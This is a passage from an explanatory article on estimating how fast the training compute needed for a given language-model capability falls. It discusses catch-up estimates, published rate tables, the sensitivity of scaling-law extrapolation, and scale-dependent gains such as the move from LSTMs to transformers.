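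The same critic thought the spread of the results was enough to discredit the method. It cannot return less than 1×, yet it had returned values from 1.15× to more than 10^16×, and small choices about the data changed them greatly. Scher answered that nobody should trust a particular number from the method, but that most of the numbers are still well above 3×. The critic agreed with that much. The data seem to be strong evidence against 3× for this index in these years, but only weak evidence for any other figure.

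Other objections concern the scores. Developers increasingly train models with popular tests in mind, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both raise later models' scores without a matching rise in general ability, which overstates the saving in compute. The choice of tests may also favour newer models, because the index included many tasks that require tool use, which almost nobody trained models to do in 2023. Scher accepted these limitations but argued that an index of current tasks is still the right one for estimating how little compute developers will soon need to match today's models on the work people want done.

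The sharpest disagreement was over compute that the method does not count. Newer models use far more computation when answering, as the Qwen pair did, so part of the apparent drop in training compute is a shift of compute from training to use. Scher gave this little weight because the total cost per task is usually small. He cited work in which a model produced a working software exploit for about $24, which would hardly deter a criminal. The critic replied that today's models are some way from catastrophic abilities, and that running costs matter for ordinary paid work. Running costs are a minor matter for estimating when a dangerous ability will become cheap to build, but a major one for estimating how fast AI is becoming cheaper overall.

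Scher's figures also mostly leave out post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers refine a model for reasoning, tool use and conversation. He believes it accounted for less than 10% of pre-training compute in the vast majority of his models, though he names Grok 4 as an exception. This omission matters more every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites GPT-5 as an efficient model because it outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests and OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI achieved this by scaling up post-training on a smaller model. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a new version of DeepSeek V4 Flash a score of 50, ten points above the April version, although the two have the same architecture. Further training is the most likely source of the gain, and an analyst who counted only pre-training compute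 could conclude that the gain took no extra compute.

### Why followers may move faster than leaders, or slower

As the previous section explained, followers know that a level is attainable and can train small models on the leader's outputs (distillation). They can also have a strong model write or clean the training text (synthetic data). In both cases, the usual count leaves out the compute used for the stronger model, so the follower appears to save more compute than the field as a whole does.

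Researchers disagree on whether to exclude distilled models. Ho and colleagues drop them from their main analysis because a distilled model's training compute is not a fair measure of what it took to produce. Scher thinks this makes no sense for catch-up progress, since developers will by default use existing models to help train new ones. A government worried about the spread of a dangerous ability cares about how much compute it takes to build that ability once another model already has it. This depends on access, since a developer that can't use a strong model would catch up more slowly. Anthropic, for example, reportedly once cut off OpenAI employees' use of Claude. Few developers disclose whether they distilled a model, so nobody can apply the exclusion reliably. Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included distilled models.

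Anson Ho, the first author of that paper and the writer of the Epoch AI newsletter's essay, thinks better data explains much of the measured progress. He cites AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points to the shift from raw web text to heavily filtered and synthetic text, often aimed at the tasks that developers care about. Surge AI, one of the companies that supply training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025. But some estimates meant to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still show very fast progress, so Ho is not convinced that better data is enough to explain the measured rates.

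Catch-up can also lag behind frontier progress. The most efficient developers may have no interest in an old level and put their best ideas into larger models, so the record for the old level is set by whoever happens to release a small model. The unoptimised schedules in the AlexNet study are a small-scale example. The previous section gave another reason, that extra compute may improve results less and less near the top. It is unclear how strong this effect is for language models. Scaling up improves text prediction by steeply diminishing amounts, but Scher doubts that scores on practical tests follow the same pattern. A measured catch-up rate of 16× is therefore compatible with a frontier rate well below or well above 16×.

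### A forecast that came due in September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher used his estimate to predict that by 29 September 2026 the least compute used to train any model with a score of 65 would be around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold reduction, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The critic of the study's method forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a reduction of about 13×, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The two therefore disagreed much less about the near future than about the method. The critic added that the target would overstate true catch-up progress because of the problems with tests and running costs described above.

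The date has passed and nobody seems to have published a verdict. One obstacle is that the index has changed several times since the forecast:

- Version 4.0 replaced tests that the leading models had mastered. According to VentureBeat, the top models had scored 73 on the previous version and scored 50 or below on the new one.
- Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June, upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights.
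- Version 4.1.1, in August, raised scores slightly. Claude Opus 5 led with 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).
- Version 4.2 followed in early September, with Artificial Analysis (2026) adding a test in which models must combine evidence from thousands of pages.
- Version 5.0 was in force by 1 November, with nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model designs, warns that a difference between scores from two versions may reflect the tests as much as the models.

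The forecast was about the ability that a score of 65 represented in 2025, so a fair test is to find which models now match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and the least compute that any of them used. It would be absurd to apply the forecast literally to the August version, where it fails because not even the leading model scored 65. Many models should match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, since Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives it 144 on Epoch AI's own index and ranks it 100th among 242 models.

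The second half is hard, as one candidate shows. In August 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index. That is one point behind the latest DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters, and almost certainly above DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The model's 27 billion parameters are public, but a compute estimate also needs the number of training tokens. If Alibaba used 18 trillion, as it did for Qwen2.5, and if every parameter takes part in processing each token, the rule of thumb gives about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is outside Scher's interval and only slightly below DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's figure. Alibaba would have had to use only about 1.2 trillion tokens to match his central forecast. This does not refute him, since Qwen 3.8 27B may be far better than the forecast requires, and a smaller or sparser model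 may have reached the level with much less compute. But small models can take a lot of compute to train, and the prediction will stay open until someone assembles the compute estimates.

### The range of published estimates

In February 2026, Ho collected the published estimates in his newsletter essay. The figures for language models were:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly reduction in compute | Uncertainty |
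|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, main approach | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | Mostly pre-training | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, own judgement | Mostly pre-training | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The estimates in the first three rows come from fitting a statistical model to many AI models at once, with the first also using the direct method as a supplement. The last two use the direct method or rely on it. Ho and colleagues made their estimate on Epoch AI's index as a check on their main result, and called it "quite unreliable" because of the small number of models.

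Post-training has no such table. Anthropic has published an estimate of 3× a year, which it calls informal and does not explain. Ho and a co-author found that the first reasoning models performed on some science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with roughly ten times the compute. This was a one-off gain, so it doesn't give a yearly rate.

Ho's best guess is that the compute needed falls about 10× a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He says this estimate could easily change from day to day. He believes progress is at least several-fold a year because different methods and individual cases both support it. For example, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after the same amount of training compute. Ho calculates from this an improvement of 2× to 5× a year. He also has doubts about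 the 10× figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make the later recipe about a million times more efficient, and the two designs do not look different enough for that. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the organisation's work on the subject, contains no newer survey.

Ho's interval of 2× to 50× is about as precise as the evidence allows. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also found that existing estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude. Some widely read summaries give narrower ranges, such as the 2× to 6× a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but that range rests on a single study from 2024 and so leaves out later reasoning models.

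Algorithmic progress can also be estimated from prices, without using training compute. In *Price of Progress* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues tracked what it costs to run a model that achieves a given score. For frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, the price fell by about 5× to 10× a year. Some of that came from sellers cutting their margins and some from cheaper chips, so they looked at open models, where competition distorts prices less, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. About 3× a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms. Pricing the whole test rather than each token matters because newer models use many more tokens to answer the same question. Scher found that prices per token fell much faster, by 37× to 82× a year.

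*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the price-based figure with two others: Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, and a guess of around 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. All three imply halving times of between six and eight months. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Epoch's figure covers pre-training compute up to 2023, Amodei's is an informed guess, and the price-based figure tracks the cost of running finished models, which can fall even if training compute doesn't. For example, a recipe that produces smaller models might use the same training compute and still halve the price of every answer.

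Secrecy hinders all the compute-based estimates, most of all at the frontier. The direct method needs a date, a score and a compute figure for each model. Dates and scores are public, and in September 2026 Epoch AI's index ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 166, Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol third with 162. But there are no reliable public figures for the compute behind closed models like these. Even the size of GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker OpenAI model that ties with Qwen 3.8 27B, is unknown.

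Missing models distort the results, and the distortion is hard to correct. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model in Grok 3's bucket, and Scher thinks it plausibly used less compute. If so, the 30,000× line would have started lower and fallen less steeply. His critic expected missing closed models to bias such estimates downwards in most cases, because efficient models with unknown compute are left out. The models with known compute are mostly open, and in 2026 those mostly trail the frontier.

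## Can fitted scaling laws stand in for training runs that were never made?

Nobody pays to train an old recipe at the size needed to match the best new models, so researchers estimate the compute it would need. They train the old recipe at several sizes they can afford, fit a curve called a *scaling law* to the results, extend it until it reaches the new recipe's result, and read off the compute at that point.

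Researchers usually fit the law to a model's *loss*, its average error in predicting text. For each token in a test text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, based on the text before it. The loss is the average of these values, measured in nats. A model with a loss of 2.20 typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 9, and a model with a loss of 2.05 gives it about 1 in 8.

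### The formula and its floor

Written in terms of training compute C, the usual law is:

**L(C) = L0 + a × C^(−α)**

The exponent α sets how quickly extra compute reduces the loss, and a sets how high the curve starts. L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses this form of the law. A more detailed version, the Chinchilla law (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), has separate terms for the number of parameters and training tokens. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) derive the simple form from the detailed one by assuming that developers always split their compute optimally between parameters and tokens.

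Solving the old recipe's formula for C at the new recipe's loss gives the new model's effective compute:

**effective compute = (a ÷ (new loss − L0))^(1/α)**

If both recipes used the same amount of compute, a cancels out:

**efficiency gain = ((old loss − L0) ÷ (new loss − L0))^(1/α)**

Suppose that at 10^24 FLOP an old recipe has a loss of 2.20 and a new one has 2.05, and that α is 0.1. With a floor of 1.70, a is about 126, and the old recipe would need (126 ÷ 0.35)^10, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, to match the new one. That is a gain of 35×. Slightly different floors give very different answers:

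| Floor (L0) | Old recipe's distance above the floor | New recipe's distance above the floor | Ratio | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.38 | 24× |
| 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.43 | 35× |
| 1.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 58× |

Raising the floor by 0.10 shortens both distances by the same amount, which is a larger share of the smaller one, so the ratio rises by 9%. The formula raises the ratio to the power 1/α, which is 10 here, so the 9% increase becomes a factor of 2.4. The effect gets stronger as the floor approaches the new recipe's loss. With a floor of 2.00, the estimated gain would be about a million, and with a floor of 2.05, the old recipe could never match the new one.

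### What the small runs leave open

The table holds α fixed, but an analyst would have to estimate both α and the floor from the small runs. Suppose the developers also trained the old recipe at 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP and got losses of 2.522 and 2.342. Those results lie exactly on the curve with a floor of 1.65 and an α of 0.1. For any other floor, the analyst can find an α that fits the smallest and largest runs exactly, so the analyst can tell the curves apart only by how well they fit the middle run.

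| Floor (L0) | α that fits the smallest and largest runs | Loss on the curve at 10^23 FLOP | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 2.355 | 11× |
| 1.00 | 0.052 | 2.351 | 13× |
| 1.65 | 0.100 | 2.342 | 24× |
| 1.75 | 0.117 | 2.339 | 32× |
| 1.90 | 0.158 | 2.332 | 80× |

Letting α vary makes the answer less sensitive to the floor. Floors of 1.65 and 1.75 now imply gains of 24× and 32×, instead of 24× and 58×. But a much wider range of floors is now plausible. If repeating the middle run could shift its loss by a little over 0.01 in either direction, all five curves are acceptable, and the gain could be anything from 11× to 80×.

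The same happens with real data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla law to each of four published sets of training runs by the standard procedure, searching from many starting points and keeping the best result. They then looked for other curves that fitted the runs at least as well, and extended them to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set. Some of that spread arises because the standard search often stops short of the best fit. To remove this problem, they built an artificial data set and used a method that guarantees a fit within 1% of the best possible. Two curves that met this standard still gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of about 75.

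Collecting more runs helps less than one might expect. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely. In a long enough extrapolation, the comparison between recipes depends mainly on their floors, so errors in the floors can change which recipe looks better. Lourie and colleagues tested this on an old question about the transformer, the standard design for language models, which is whether the step that keeps its internal numbers in a manageable range should come before or after each layer's main computation. The "before" design did better at every size where the curves were reliable. It stayed ahead when the two designs shared a floor, but when each had its own floor, the "after" design appeared to overtake it at sizes nobody had trained.

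The reliability of a fitted law also depends on which runs are used. Many researchers keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters constant as they scale up. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes it very hard to estimate the law's parameter and data terms separately, because both quantities rise together. Published margins of error may not reflect these problems. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) reports that standard confidence intervals are too narrow outside the range of compute used for the fit, which is where they are needed to measure frontier gains.

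### One law for 231 models

Nobody has used the recipes of 2014 or 2018 to train models at a full range of sizes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), the standard statistical estimate of efficiency gains in language models, instead fits a single scaling law to models that many different groups had already trained. The data came from around 200 papers, plus the team's own evaluations of 25 models. Of more than 400 models, 231 had all the necessary information: a publication date, a number of parameters, a training set size, and a loss on one of three standard collections of text. These 231 date from 2012 to 2023.

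The team took the Chinchilla law and added the calendar year:

**L = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β**

**effective parameters = parameters × e^(g × years since the start)**

Effective data has the same form, with its own growth rate. A 2020 model therefore counts as larger and as having more training data than a 2015 model with the same actual size and data. The two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

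Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this law, testing each by leaving out a model and predicting its loss from the rest. The version they chose explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out models' losses. It implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6. Their published conference paper gives a range of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to the 1.5× to 64× a year in the previous section's table.

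Their main scaling laws have no floor on the loss, because the data were too poor to estimate one. Adding a floor made little difference to the halving time. This supports their estimate of the average rate within their data, but gives less support for extrapolating to much lower losses, where the floor matters most.

The fitted trend implies that better recipes reduced the compute needed by about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues warn against treating this figure as a measurement. No pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×, and early researchers probably did not train models large enough to reveal one. Ho and colleagues also note that a recipe's advantage may change with scale, which their main law does not allow for.

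### Separating better recipes from bigger runs

Over the period that the study covers, models got bigger while recipes got better. A statistical fit then has trouble deciding which change reduced the loss. Consider a simplified law with no floor, and suppose that every developer used ten times more compute each year and that the logarithm of the loss (base ten) fell by 0.10 a year. Compute would explain α of that fall and better recipes would explain the rest:

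| α | Yearly fall due to compute | Yearly fall due to recipes | Implied yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.8× |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10× |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 10,000× |

All three rows fit the invented data perfectly. Real developers scaled up at different paces, so comparing models of about the same date that used different amounts of compute gives some information about α. Ho and colleagues list the overlap between scaling and better algorithms among their study's limitations.

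Those comparisons work only if models of the same date had equally good recipes. The fitted law assumes this by making recipe quality depend only on the date. In the Epoch AI newsletter in 2026, Ho called the assumption "clearly false", since some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out what this does to the estimate. A laboratory can test its recipe in small experiments before it decides how much to spend on a large run, so the quality of the recipe may influence the amount of compute. The error can go in either direction:

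- If laboratories with better recipes also train on more data, the fit credits the data with some of what the recipes achieved. It overestimates the effect of scale and underestimates algorithmic progress.
- If laboratories with better recipes use less data, because they can lead the market without it, the fit underestimates the effect of scale and overestimates algorithmic progress.

To gauge the size of the error, Whitfill simulated data with the dataset sizes and dates of the real models and a true rate of progress in data efficiency of 45% a year. The method gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when the correlation between recipe quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions against taking the exact figures too seriously, because they depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ.

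His other evidence comes from controlled experiments that keep the recipe the same while the data grows. These give a value of about 0.37 for β, the exponent for data, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly effect divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. If the same correction applied to all compute, the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months, and the efficiency gain would be only about 1.1× a year.

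Ho described this as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper, but a ninefold correction is probably too large. Whitfill calls it a first-pass figure and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One is that the experimental fits include a floor and Ho and colleagues' main versions do not. In the three-run example above, dropping the floor lowers α from 0.100 to 0.030 on the same data. It also lowers the implied gain from 24× to 11×, so a low exponent need not mean that the estimate of progress is too high. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference between the exponents to the scale of the models in their data.

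Despite this objection, Whitfill is still right that, more generally, an analyst can't tell from a list of published models how much of the difference between two laboratories comes from their recipes. He suggests running experiments that vary compute and algorithms independently, or finding something that changed laboratories' compute without affecting their algorithms. The first suggestion again requires training old recipes at a range of sizes.

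### How extrapolated curves have fared

The early history of scaling laws gives reasons for caution. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that as compute grows, developers should increase a model's parameters much faster than its training data. Developers followed this advice, so several of the large models of the next two years had too little training data for their size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Ho and colleagues calculate that the new rule reduces the compute needed for a given loss by 2× to 4× at the scale of the leading models when they wrote. This counts as an efficiency gain, but it also means that a curve fitted to models built under the 2020 rule would have overestimated the compute those designs needed.

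The disagreement came largely from details that matter most in small models. Lourie and colleagues report that later work traced it to how researchers counted parameters, how gradually they raised the learning rate at the start of training, and whether they tuned the settings separately at each size. In their own experiments on tuning, trying 16 combinations of settings at each size was not enough to reliably estimate a scaling law for small models, and an accurate estimate took 256. An old recipe that nobody has tuned that thoroughly may look worse at small sizes than it really is, which would distort the extrapolation.

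In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' published graphs and found that one of the paper's three fits did not match the data. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding the published values made the predictions worse. Once corrected, the fit agreed with the other two. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in fitting methods can change a study's conclusions and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work.

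Some early predictions were accurate. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it announced that it had predicted the model's final loss on a private collection of code by extrapolating from models trained with 10,000 times less compute. It published a graph of the prediction without the actual amounts of compute, so outsiders could not use it to calculate an efficiency gain.

More recent tests are easier to check. The largest public one comes from Marin, an open project that trains language models. Its Delphi models were trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, and the team registered its forecast of the largest model's loss before training it. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and relied on runs that used 300 times less compute.

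*Meta Models* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of training, reused the same runs to compare methods. Each method could use the 81 runs up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP to predict seven larger ones. Marin's forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, and an ordinary Chinchilla fit missed by 0.149. The best method, which used a machine-learning model to correct the Chinchilla fit, missed by 0.009 on average, but its error grew from 0.005 at 10^21 FLOP to 0.032 at 10^23.

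The Delphi runs are also among the four data sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found curves that fit equally well but gave compute estimates at least 14× apart. The forecast therefore depended heavily on how the analysts fitted the small runs, as well as on the runs themselves. This makes Marin's early registration valuable, because the team could not have chosen its curve after seeing the result.

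Other tests gave mixed results. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle-physics data and then predicted five larger ones, trained with up to 113 times the compute, with a largest error of 0.66%. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a law fitted to language models of 14 and 30 million parameters predicted the loss of models up to 20 times larger with a typical error of about 8%, compared with about 5% on the models used for the fit. The paper describes this as a clean transfer, and it may be accurate enough for a developer choosing how much data to collect.

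### From a good forecast of loss to a measured gain

Estimating an efficiency gain takes a more accurate curve than predicting loss does, because a small error in loss becomes a large error in compute. The invented recipes have a floor of 1.65 and an α of 0.1. If the fitted curve is slightly too high at the point where the old recipe actually reaches a loss of 2.05, an analyst would overestimate the compute needed by the amounts in the table. The errors in loss come from the tests above, but the conversion to compute is only illustrative, because each test used different text and a different recipe.

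| Source of the error | Error in loss | Overestimate of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Marin's forecast of its largest run | 0.2% | 1.1× |
| Marin's forecasts, average of seven runs | 0.018 nats | 1.6× |
| Best method in *Meta Models*, largest run | 0.032 nats | 2.2× |
| Ordinary Chinchilla fit to the same runs | 0.149 nats | 24× |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | about 8% | 34× |

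The last two errors are about as large as the 0.15 difference between the old recipe and the new one, so an analyst with a curve that inaccurate could not tell a 24× gain from no gain. With a forecast as good as Marin's, the estimated gain would be accurate to within a factor of two, which is better than most published estimates of the yearly rate.

Marin's result therefore makes the substitute credible if the recipe stays the same at every size, someone runs many small experiments with it, and the missing run is not too far beyond the largest of them in compute. In the invented example, the old recipe would need 24 to 58 times more compute than its largest run, well within the 300× that Marin covered. The 22,000× that Ho and colleagues extrapolated is far outside that range. The largest commercial models are too, because they have used more than 1,000 times the 10^23 FLOP of Marin's biggest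 run.

Scores on practical tests are harder to extrapolate than loss. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI extended trends in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, to models with ten times more compute. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score and about 18 for individual tasks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) extrapolated less far, to models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, and had average errors below 3 points. It excluded results less than 5 points above random guessing because they were too noisy to fit.

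Using loss avoids that difficulty only while the training data stays the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that models trained on the same text with equal loss have equal abilities, whatever their size or architecture. When the text differs, two models can have the same loss but different abilities, and neither the loss nor the test scores of small models are then much use for predicting the abilities of large ones. This seriously limits measurement of real recipes, because Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the recent progress. A laboratory could retrain a 2023 architecture at ten sizes and forecast its loss at 10^26 FLOP to within 1%, and still not know how much the better training text of 2026 had contributed.

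## Does an efficiency gain stay the same size as training runs grow?

Extrapolating an efficiency gain from one capability level to the frontier is valid only if the two recipes' curves are parallel, meaning the gain is the same at every score.

### Parallel and non-parallel curves

So far, the invented recipes A and B have each gained 10 points from ten times more compute, so B's advantage has stayed the same size. Suppose instead that B gains 15 points per tenfold increase and still scores 40 at 10^23 FLOP. B then needs 10^24 FLOP to score 55, where A needs 10^25.5, and 10^25 FLOP to score 70, where A needs 10^27. The efficiency gain therefore grows from 10× at a score of 40 to about 32× at 55 and 100× at 70. If B gained only 8 points per tenfold increase, its advantage would shrink as the runs grow.

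| Score | Compute A needs (FLOP) | Gain if B adds 10 points per tenfold | Gain if B adds 15 | Gain if B adds 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10^24 | 10× | 10× | 10× |
| 55 | 10^25.5 | 10× | 32× | 4.2× |
| 70 | 10^27 | 10× | 100× | 1.8× |
| 85 | 10^28.5 | 10× | 316× | 0.75× |

If B gains 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, its advantage disappears at a score of 80, and above that A is the better recipe. An analyst who compared the two only at a score of 40 would see a tenfold gain in every case.

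The ratio of the slopes sets how fast the gain changes:

**change in the gain, in OOMs, for each tenfold increase in B's compute = (B's slope ÷ A's slope) − 1**

For slopes of 15 and 10 this is 0.5, so the gain roughly triples with every tenfold increase in B's compute. For slopes of 8 and 10 it is −0.2, so the gain falls by a factor of about 1.6 with every tenfold increase. Assuming parallel curves gives B's largest run, at 10^25 FLOP, an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. The correct figure is 10^27 with the steeper curve and about 4 × 10^25 with the shallower one.

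A recipe change whose gain varies with compute in this way is a *scale-dependent improvement*. In a case as clean as this one, two score levels are enough to detect it. A's runs reach scores of 40 and 50, where the steeper B's gains would be 10× and about 22×. Real measurements are noisier, and most of the estimates in the previous sections assume that the gain is the same at every scale.

### From LSTMs to transformers

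The most thorough test of that assumption compares the transformer with the LSTM, the leading language model design before it. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Model sizes ranged from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the transformer and 11 million for the LSTM. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

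To reach a loss of 5.3, the transformer needed about 10^15 FLOP and the LSTM about 6.3 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, the transformer needed about 3 × 10^16 FLOP and the LSTM 26 times as much. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage roughly quadrupled while its compute grew thirtyfold.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted each curve with a scaling law, using the same floor of 1.9 for both designs, and got exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the floor is shared, the rule for slopes also applies to exponents. The result of 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1 is about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Going from 10^15 to 10^23 FLOP takes eight such increases, which raise the advantage from 6.3× to roughly 8,000×.

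That calculation covers the change of architecture and the later refinements to transformers. The paper's first version, from November 2025, also includes a doubling for mixture-of-experts designs and arrives at 21,400× for 2025, when its trend line for notable models stands at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. It breaks down as follows:

- The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes 846×.
- The 2022 rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, which replaced the 2020 rule described in the previous section, contributes nearly 10×.
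- Everything else contributes less than 3×.

The two large changes account for 91% of the total, counted in orders of magnitude. Both depend on scale, but the saving from the second shrinks before it grows. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching rules saves about 2.6× for an old-rule model trained with 10^16 FLOP, almost nothing at 10^19 and about 7× at 10^23. Someone who compared the rules only at 10^19 FLOP would have concluded that the choice didn't matter.

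The many smaller changes to the transformer since 2017 seem to give an efficiency gain that stays about the same size as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt a transformer in its early style, undoing four later refinements, and found nearly the same scaling exponent as for the modern one. They also found that multiplying the gains from individual refinements overstates the total. Measured one at a time, the four gains multiply to about 3.4×, but the full modern design was only 1.33× more efficient than the early one. Removing one part from a design built around it exaggerates what that part contributes. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

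### How much of past progress was really scale

These results suggest that much of the 22,000× gain Ho and colleagues estimated for the decade up to 2023 may have come from running a few good methods at ever larger scale, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100× of it, even after adding improvements from other papers that they had not tested themselves. When they let compute grow as it did historically, they could account for 6,930× over the same period.

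Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the 21,400× efficiency gain would have been 155×. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and the switch to transformers would still have accounted for almost all of the gain.

Because efficiency gains can depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older recipe is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues compare the same series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models with both LSTMs and ordinary transformers. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. They assume that the gain over transformers stays at 2×, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero. Comparisons with a design from 2012 could therefore show rapid progress even in years when researchers found no improvement on current models.

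### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The transformer runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, but the total is an estimate for 10^23 FLOP. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Marin's successful forecast of loss, described in the previous section, reached across about two and a half orders of magnitude. Ho adds that scale dependence may itself change with scale, so a steeper slope at 10^16 FLOP might not persist at 10^23.

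The gap in the evidence is wider for the LSTM. Ho notes that its runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP. A 26× gain at 3 × 10^16 FLOP means that an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match the transformer, so even the 26× figure seems to depend on the fitted curve. A later version of the paper extends the LSTMs to about 20 million parameters to narrow the gap.

The later version also lowers the total for 2023 from 6,930× to the 3,360× quoted earlier and tests how much that figure depends on the gap between the exponents. Making the gap a quarter smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. Letting the curves also shift within the range of the experiments widens this to between 17× and 2.16 million×. The choice of floor matters much less here than in the previous section's example, because Gundlach and colleagues use the same floor for every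 design.

The LSTMs may also have been less well tuned, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered settings could shrink the gap. Earlier studies also disagree. One, on speech models, found that transformers scale better than LSTMs, and another found little difference between transformers and designs that mix the two.

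Translation systems from 2017 provide a rough check on the extrapolation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, described in the next part of this section, compares the compute behind those systems and puts the transformer's advantage over its rivals at 20× to 50×. Gundlach and colleagues' first version extrapolated an advantage of about 91× over LSTMs at the scale of the original transformer. The tasks and rival systems differ, so a two- to fivefold discrepancy is not alarming, but it suggests that the extrapolation may be too high even a short distance beyond the experiments.

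The evidence therefore supports the direction of the result much more strongly than its size. Ho's further reservation is that models kept improving in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little. Scale-dependent architectures can't explain that, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### Sorting improvements by their need for compute

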